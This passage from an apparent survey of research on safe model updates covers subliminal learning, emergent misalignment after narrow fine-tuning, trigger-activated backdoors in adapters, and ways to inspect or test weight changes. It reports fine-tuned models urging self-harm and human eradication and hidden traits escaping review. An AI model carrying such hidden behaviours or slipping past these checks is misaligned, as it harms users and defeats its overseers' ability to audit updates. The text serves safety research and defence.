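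Subliminal learning can transfer more than a preference for an animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on unrelated data, although it stayed below the teacher's. The paper also reports the transfer of backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Reading the training data can also mislead people, even when its content is plain to see. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money and called for the eradication of humans. Betley and colleagues named this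 emergent misalignment.

How often researchers see the effect depends on which questions they ask. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions its researchers had selected after seeing results. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, to subtract the effect of learning to write code at all. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Other data can have stronger effects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates on unrelated questions of 26.8% after narrow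 fine-tuning on medicine, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports.

A competent programmer would have rejected the insecure code in the original experiment. The experiment therefore shows that a reader can badly underestimate the damage from bad data, but not that the data looks safe. Domingues and colleagues cite more worrying cases, in which every example was innocuous on its own. One dataset consisted of facts that together implied a persona, and another consisted of aesthetic preferences.

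Schreiber and Goldstein's training curves are stronger evidence against relying on the text. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and was no more misaligned than the model trained on secure code. It became misaligned later, on data from the same collection. Across seven such runs, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last safe point. The same training set can therefore produce a safe or an unsafe model depending on when training stops, so a reviewer can't predict which it will be by reading the set.

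Running the model before applying an update may reveal more about the update's effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

Reading self-edits is still worthwhile because reviewers can catch false statements, private information and openly harmful instructions. For example, they can reject, without running an experiment, a self-edit containing the claim that Birmingham is the capital of the UK. But their approval after reading is weak evidence that an update is safe.

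### Displaying weights as pictures

Software can easily display a weight matrix as an image, with each number as a shade of grey. In *Images as Weight Matrices*, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) did this for a DeltaNet model that learned to classify photographs from five labelled examples per class. After every example, they displayed two of the model's 16-by-16 fast weight matrices and the change the example caused. The model classified 62.5% of new photographs correctly, so the matrices contained useful information about the classes, but the images were meaningless patches.

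They then trained a network to write weight matrices that look like pictures. Their "fast weight painter" treats a 64-by-64 colour image as three weight matrices, one each for red, green and blue. It starts from zeros and applies the delta rule repeatedly, adding one outer product per colour at each step, until a face, a church or an animal appears. A second network learns to distinguish these images from real photographs, and the painter learns to make them harder to distinguish. The images were recognisable, though much worse than those of StyleGAN2, a specialised image generator. The delta rule produced much better images than purely additive writing.

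The painter and DeltaNet use the same update rule. People can understand the painter's matrices because it was trained to make pictures, and those matrices don't compute anything. DeltaNet was trained only to give correct answers, so nothing in its training pushed its matrices to look like anything recognisable. Displaying every change to a model's weights would satisfy a demand for transparency without helping anyone predict the model's behaviour.

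### Finding a word in an adapter

Programs can get more out of weights than people can. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, searched for subliminal traits directly in the adapters of students trained on number sequences. Their "weight lens" first runs the base model on phrases that end in a given word $w$, and uses the resulting activity to find a direction $\hat\tau_w$ that represents the word. It then measures how strongly the changes to the weight matrices, $\Delta W_m$, push the model's activity along that direction:

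$$s(w) = \sum_m \big\lVert \hat\tau_w^\top \Delta W_m \big\rVert^2$$

For example, a rank-1 change might add the pattern $(3, 1)$ whenever it detects a feature of strength 1. If the direction for "owl" is $(1, 0)$ and the direction for "teal" is $(0, 1)$, "owl" scores 9 and "teal" scores 1.

Amjith and colleagues ranked 12,688 English words in this way for 30 students, whose teachers loved one of three animals or three colours. The right word came first for 24 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the other six, a closely related word ranked higher: "kitten" above "cat" for the cat students, and "turquoise" above "teal" for one other student. The scores also almost perfectly separated students with a trait from those without one. In this experiment, a reader could find the trait in the weights even though the training data gave no sign of it.

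The lens also identified the trait more often than questioning the student did. Given 30 possible answers, it ranked the trait first for 25 students. Ranking the same answers by the probability each student assigned them put the trait first for at most 17.

The method worked much less well when the teacher hated the trait. For 19 such students, the highest-scoring words were negative ones like "coward" and "stressful", and the trait never reached the top ten. A revised version, which removes each top word's direction before searching for the next, found the trait within 20 words for ten of the 19. The method also needs a list of candidate words, so it is better suited to detecting a broad preference than a reset code.

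*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) classifies adapters and predicts their performance from the weights alone. It first converts each adapter to a standard form, so that pairs of $A$ and $B$ with the same product look the same.

### Asking the changed model to describe itself

Another approach is to have the changed model describe its own update. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They first made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. They trained the interpreting adapter on 4,660 of these and tested whether it could make the model name the topics of the other 100.

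An automatic judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. With the interpreting adapter, Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76. Without it, the model scored 1.21 when asked directly what topic it had trained on and 1.38 when asked 20 ordinary questions. A second interpreting adapter, trained to recover the common headline behind a set of fine-tuning stories, scored 4.22.

Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines, and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics. Goel and colleagues also trained a version to report the secret codes, but it got none of 100 right in any of the five models they tried. A reviewer could therefore learn that an adapter adds a hidden behavior involving basketball, but not which code triggers it.

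Swadha and colleagues tried to recover whole documents from adapters that LatentSkill's hypernetwork had written for Qwen3-8B. Adapters for different skills were mostly alike, with an average similarity of 0.88 on a scale where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. After subtracting the common part, the team could identify the right document among 237 candidates for all 37 test adapters. But identifying an adapter's source document is much easier than reading what the adapter contains.

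The researchers measured the second ability by counting how many of a document's key instructions appeared in the recovered version. As a check, they repeated each test with an adapter for a different skill.

| Method | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter | Recovered text that the original doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the most similar known document | 26.9% | – | 66% |
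| Writing from an encoding of the weights | 20.9% | 23.1% | 55% |
| Running the adapted model, with hints from its weights | 43.7% | 1.3% | 39% |
| Running the adapted model alone | 38.7% | 1.5% | 39% |

The writer that worked from encoded weights did as well with the wrong adapter as with the right one, so it was producing generic advice. Running the adapted model with a small trained writing adapter on top worked far better, but that method still missed more than half of the instructions, and 39% of what it wrote wasn't in the original. A reviewer couldn't rely on such a document to show that an adapter contains nothing beyond what the document lists.

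Adapters trained only on answers, and not to reproduce the document, are harder to check. Trained writers recovered just 1% to 2% of the instructions from these adapters, which Swadha and colleagues consider the more common kind. An agent did better by running the original and adapted models on household tasks and writing down how they differed. The skills it wrote restored 58% to 71% of the adapter's benefit. However, when an adapter's behaviour was easy to guess, a similar agent without access to the adapter wrote equally good skills.

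Programs can therefore detect some specific effects of a weight change, such as whether it makes the model favour a particular animal. But none of these methods can fully describe an unfamiliar weight change.

### Records, limits and removal

The practical safeguards mostly work for both direct weight changes and generated training data. The simplest is to keep the input text for each update, so that if a manual turns out to be wrong, the developer can find every update that came from it.

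A developer who keeps the text and the exact versions of the hypernetwork and base model can generate the same adapter again, apart from rounding error. *vSFT* points out that developers can store and edit adapters as text and generate the weights only when needed. Repeating a fine-tuning run also requires the examples, their order, the settings and the random numbers. In both cases, these records show where an update came from, but not everything it does.

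Limiting an adapter's size protects less than it seems to, because even an adapter too small to store many facts can change a model's character. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which rank-1 adapters caused emergent misalignment. In Nief and colleagues' tests, a rank-1 adapter was enough to make a student model mention wolves in 38.9% of its answers when the system prompt named Claude. Limiting an adapter's strength may help more, but it also weakens corrections to what the model has already learned.

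A developer can remove a separate adapter whether it was trained or written directly. Direct writing has an advantage when there are many updates. A hypernetwork such as Doc-to-LoRA writes each document's adapter for the same frozen base model, so removing one from a stack leaves the others unchanged. When a model is fine-tuned on one text after another, each update depends on the weights left by the earlier ones. Subtracting an early update then leaves the later ones fitted to weights the model no longer has. With fast weights, the software can undo an update by restoring a saved copy or ending the sequence.

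Removing an adapter doesn't undo what the model did while using it. If the model wrote text that later became training data for another copy, subliminal learning could pass a trait to that copy even after the adapter was removed.

### Testing updates that take less than a second

Testing the changed model is the most important safeguard because it measures behaviour directly, however the update was produced. It can still miss problems. The ChatGPT student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with a system prompt, but a test without one would have found only 13.0%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three methods for preventing misalignment made it rarer, but it still reappeared in certain contexts, including harmless ones.

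When a model is updated by training on generated data, people can test it during training as well as afterward, which is how Schreiber and Goldstein found their safe stopping points. A hypernetwork produces the finished adapter in one pass, so there are no earlier versions to go back to. The closest equivalent would be to test the adapter at several strengths.

Thorough tests for misaligned behaviour are large. For example, Domingues and colleagues' benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. The model being tested answers each open-ended question ten times, and two other models grade the answers. Domingues and colleagues found that fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in quite different ways, so a short test with a single score could hide the difference.

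If every item needed ten answers and a server could produce and grade 100 answers per second (an assumed figure), the full test would take more than five minutes. Distillation on 100 generated questions takes over ten minutes per text, so the test would add about 50% to that time. Doc-to-LoRA writes an adapter in about 0.2 seconds, so the test would take about 1,600 times as long as writing the adapter. A service that converted 5,000 documents a day would need 17 minutes to write the adapters and about 18 days of server time to test them.

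Human review is too slow to keep up, whether a network writes weight changes directly or generates training data. Someone who reads 250 words per minute needs two minutes for a 500-word self-edit, while SEAL writes, trains on and tests one in less than a minute of computing time. Reading 200 self-edits would take most of a working day.

Developers can test an adapter before applying it. The model could answer with the document in its prompt while the tests run, then switch to the adapter if it passes. Testing makes the update slower, but the adapter still saves memory once it is in use. Developers can also test the hypernetwork once on thousands of sample documents. That would give a failure rate for ordinary documents, but it would be a poor guide to documents that an attacker wrote to cause a failure.

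Checks on the weights themselves might be fast enough to run on every adapter. The weight lens, for example, doesn't run the changed model. Schreiber and Goldstein also describe a method by Fierro and Roger that compares a weight change with a known direction of misalignment, although it has been tried only on models with about 7 billion weights. Both methods were developed for fine-tuned models, and adapters from a hypernetwork may need extra preparation because they have so much in common with one another. When Swadha and colleagues subtracted the common part from LatentSkill's adapters, 73% of the 40 words that each adapter promoted most appeared in its source document, compared with 40% without that step.
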